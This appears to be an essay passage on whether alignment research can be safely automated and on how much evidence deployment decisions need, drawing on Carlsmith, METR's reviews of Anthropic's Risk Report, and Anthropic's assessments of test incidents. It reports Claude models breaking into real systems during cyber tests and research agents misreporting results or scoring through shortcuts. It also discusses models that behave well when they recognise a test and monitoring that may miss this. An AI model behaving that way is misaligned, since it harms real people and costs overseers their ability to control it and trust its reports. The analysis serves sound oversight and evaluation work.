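Anthropic gives three reasons for automating one part of alignment research, correcting known faults such as deception. First, public benchmarks can measure success. Second, researchers' time is the bottleneck, because they have to repeatedly propose a method, run the experiment and check the result. Third, Anthropic cites Bowkis and colleagues to argue that this work is comparatively safe to automate.

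The two sides partly agree, since Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to optimise alignment scores at an early stage, while people judge what the scores mean. Anthropic's agents used the benchmarks to find useful training methods, but a method that did well on two prompt-injection benchmarks failed on two others. A deception benchmark can show that a method reduces the kind of deception it measures, but not how much deception of other kinds remains, which a company needs to know before it deploys the model.

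In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a broader case for optimism. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work has a score to improve, normal science has experiments that people must interpret, and conceptual research has questions that neither experiments nor formal proofs help much to answer. Much alignment research is experimental and looks to Carlsmith like normal science, which humanity has a good record of evaluating. Most of the interpretability experiments that agents run also belong in this group.

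A commenter on the essay objected that an experiment can mislead everyone who repeats it. Two published experiments measured how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals and got about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating either one would give the same number again. The commenter believed that one of them wasn't measuring reabsorption at all, and argued that people discover such mistakes by thinking about what an experiment measures. Carlsmith replied that once someone suspects a mistake, a new experiment can test for it. The commenter answered that people can usually check a missing idea that an AI reviewer points out, but can't check the reviewer's conclusion that nothing is missing. Carlsmith considered this a problem for AI research in every field, and therefore not evidence that alignment is harder than biology.

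Feature 19127 in SAEScientist-Bench may or may not detect the letters "cat". One extra control text could settle the question, as Carlsmith would expect, but somebody still has to think of that control.

Another commenter pointed out that developers can try again after failing to make a model more capable, but may not be able to after failing to align one. Carlsmith broadly agreed. This is the strongest objection to treating alignment as normal science, because some of the outcomes that would show a theory is mistaken are unsafe to let happen.

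Testing a model can itself cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

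Researchers were able to study transcripts of those nine runs, and the institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. Researchers can therefore learn by trial and error from common, limited failures, but not from rare catastrophes. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that a model does something catastrophic in fewer than one in a million runs, a team would need about 3 million runs without a failure, and a single failure could be the catastrophe itself. Researchers instead have to infer the risk from milder failures, weaker models or a model's internals, and Bowkis and colleagues reasonably call that inference hard to supervise.

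People can disagree about the inference even when they agree on the facts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic first told Congress in a letter that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back.

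### METR's review of Anthropic's conclusion

Anthropic's Risk Report, published in August, is a public example of a conclusion about alignment. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. The previous report had rated it "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The assessment draws on much more than interpretability, but an outside review of it shows the scrutiny any finding would face if used as evidence in such an assessment.

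Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, so the evidence might have looked the same for an unsafe model.

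Anthropic and METR agreed on the rating for different reasons, and the reason affects how long the rating stays valid. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough, each more capable model needs a new assessment, and the old one gives little evidence that the risk is still low.

METR's reviewers read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read all 186 public pages carefully would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

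METR describes its review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it altogether. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The power to veto can still mislead the public, because people reading a published review can't tell whether another one was blocked.

In November METR published a separate study, done with much more access, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing but can't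 check METR's reasoning, which matters because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Outside reviewers can also find plain errors. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that its summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone.

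Preparing for an outside review can also expose gaps in an automated search. Anthropic first had an agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts for break-ins. The agent found three, which would have looked like a complete count. Only while collecting material for METR did Anthropic discover that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

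Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check it effectively. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. The October review, published after Gyges's criticism, was blunt enough to suggest that these ties don't prevent METR from criticising Anthropic. Gyges's point about power is harder to answer, because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it, so METR can't stop a release even if it calls the evidence inadequate.

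### What each use should require

Following a mistaken lead wastes some computing time. Publishing a mistaken finding can mislead other researchers for months, and a mistake in a deployment decision could contribute to the release of a dangerous model. The requirements proposed in the table therefore become stricter as the potential harm from an error increases. The last column gives the basis for each one.

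| Requirement | Research lead | Published claim | Deployment decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A record of the code, data, settings and every run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Evidence |
| A control, plus a causal test for any causal claim | Control only | Yes | Yes | Evidence |
| A held-out test with a pass mark fixed in advance | No | Yes | Yes | Evidence |
| A person compares each claim with the run behind it | No | Yes | Yes | Evidence that agents misreport, judgement that people will notice |
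| Independent replication | No | If affordable | Yes | Evidence that plain repeats share mistakes, judgement on how many replications |
| The same result on the final weights | No | No | Yes | Judgement |
| Tests that cover the situations the model will meet | No | No | Yes | Judgement |
| The method catches models that researchers made unsafe | No | No | Yes | Judgement |
| A list of the software, models and assumptions shared with other evidence | No | No | Yes | Arithmetic, judgement on what to list |
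| Outside reviewers who can see withheld evidence and publish their view | No | No | Yes | Evidence from a few cases |

The first three requirements have the best support, because each addresses a failure that researchers have seen in agents' work: a hidden 20-example limit, a correlation reported as a cause, and scores that came from shortcuts. The requirements for deployment rely more on judgement. For instance, repeating a test on the final weights is reasonable, but the studies of research agents don't show how often a finding fails to carry over to them. No one has shown that a company that followed the whole list would make better decisions.

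Someone also has to decide how strong the evidence must be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 1,000 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the odds that the model is safe should be at least 1,000 to 1. If the odds start out even and each harness has a 10% chance of being one that passes any model, safe or not, three independent harnesses could bring the odds close to 1,000 to 1 but not all the way there, however many findings they produced. Interpretability would have to be combined with other evidence, such as limits on what the model can do.

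The lying feature from the start of this example would already be a good lead. If the result held up in a held-out test, the team could publish the claim that turning the feature up makes this model give more false answers. Before treating the feature's inactivity as evidence of honesty, the team would have to show that the feature becomes active in models trained to lie, including ones that behave well when they recognise a test. The team would also have to repeat the safety tests on the final weights, using the kinds of tasks the model will do.

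All of this applies to evidence that a model is safe. A warning should need much less support. If the feature became active during a safety test, that would be only a lead, but the team should delay the release until it knew why the feature had activated.
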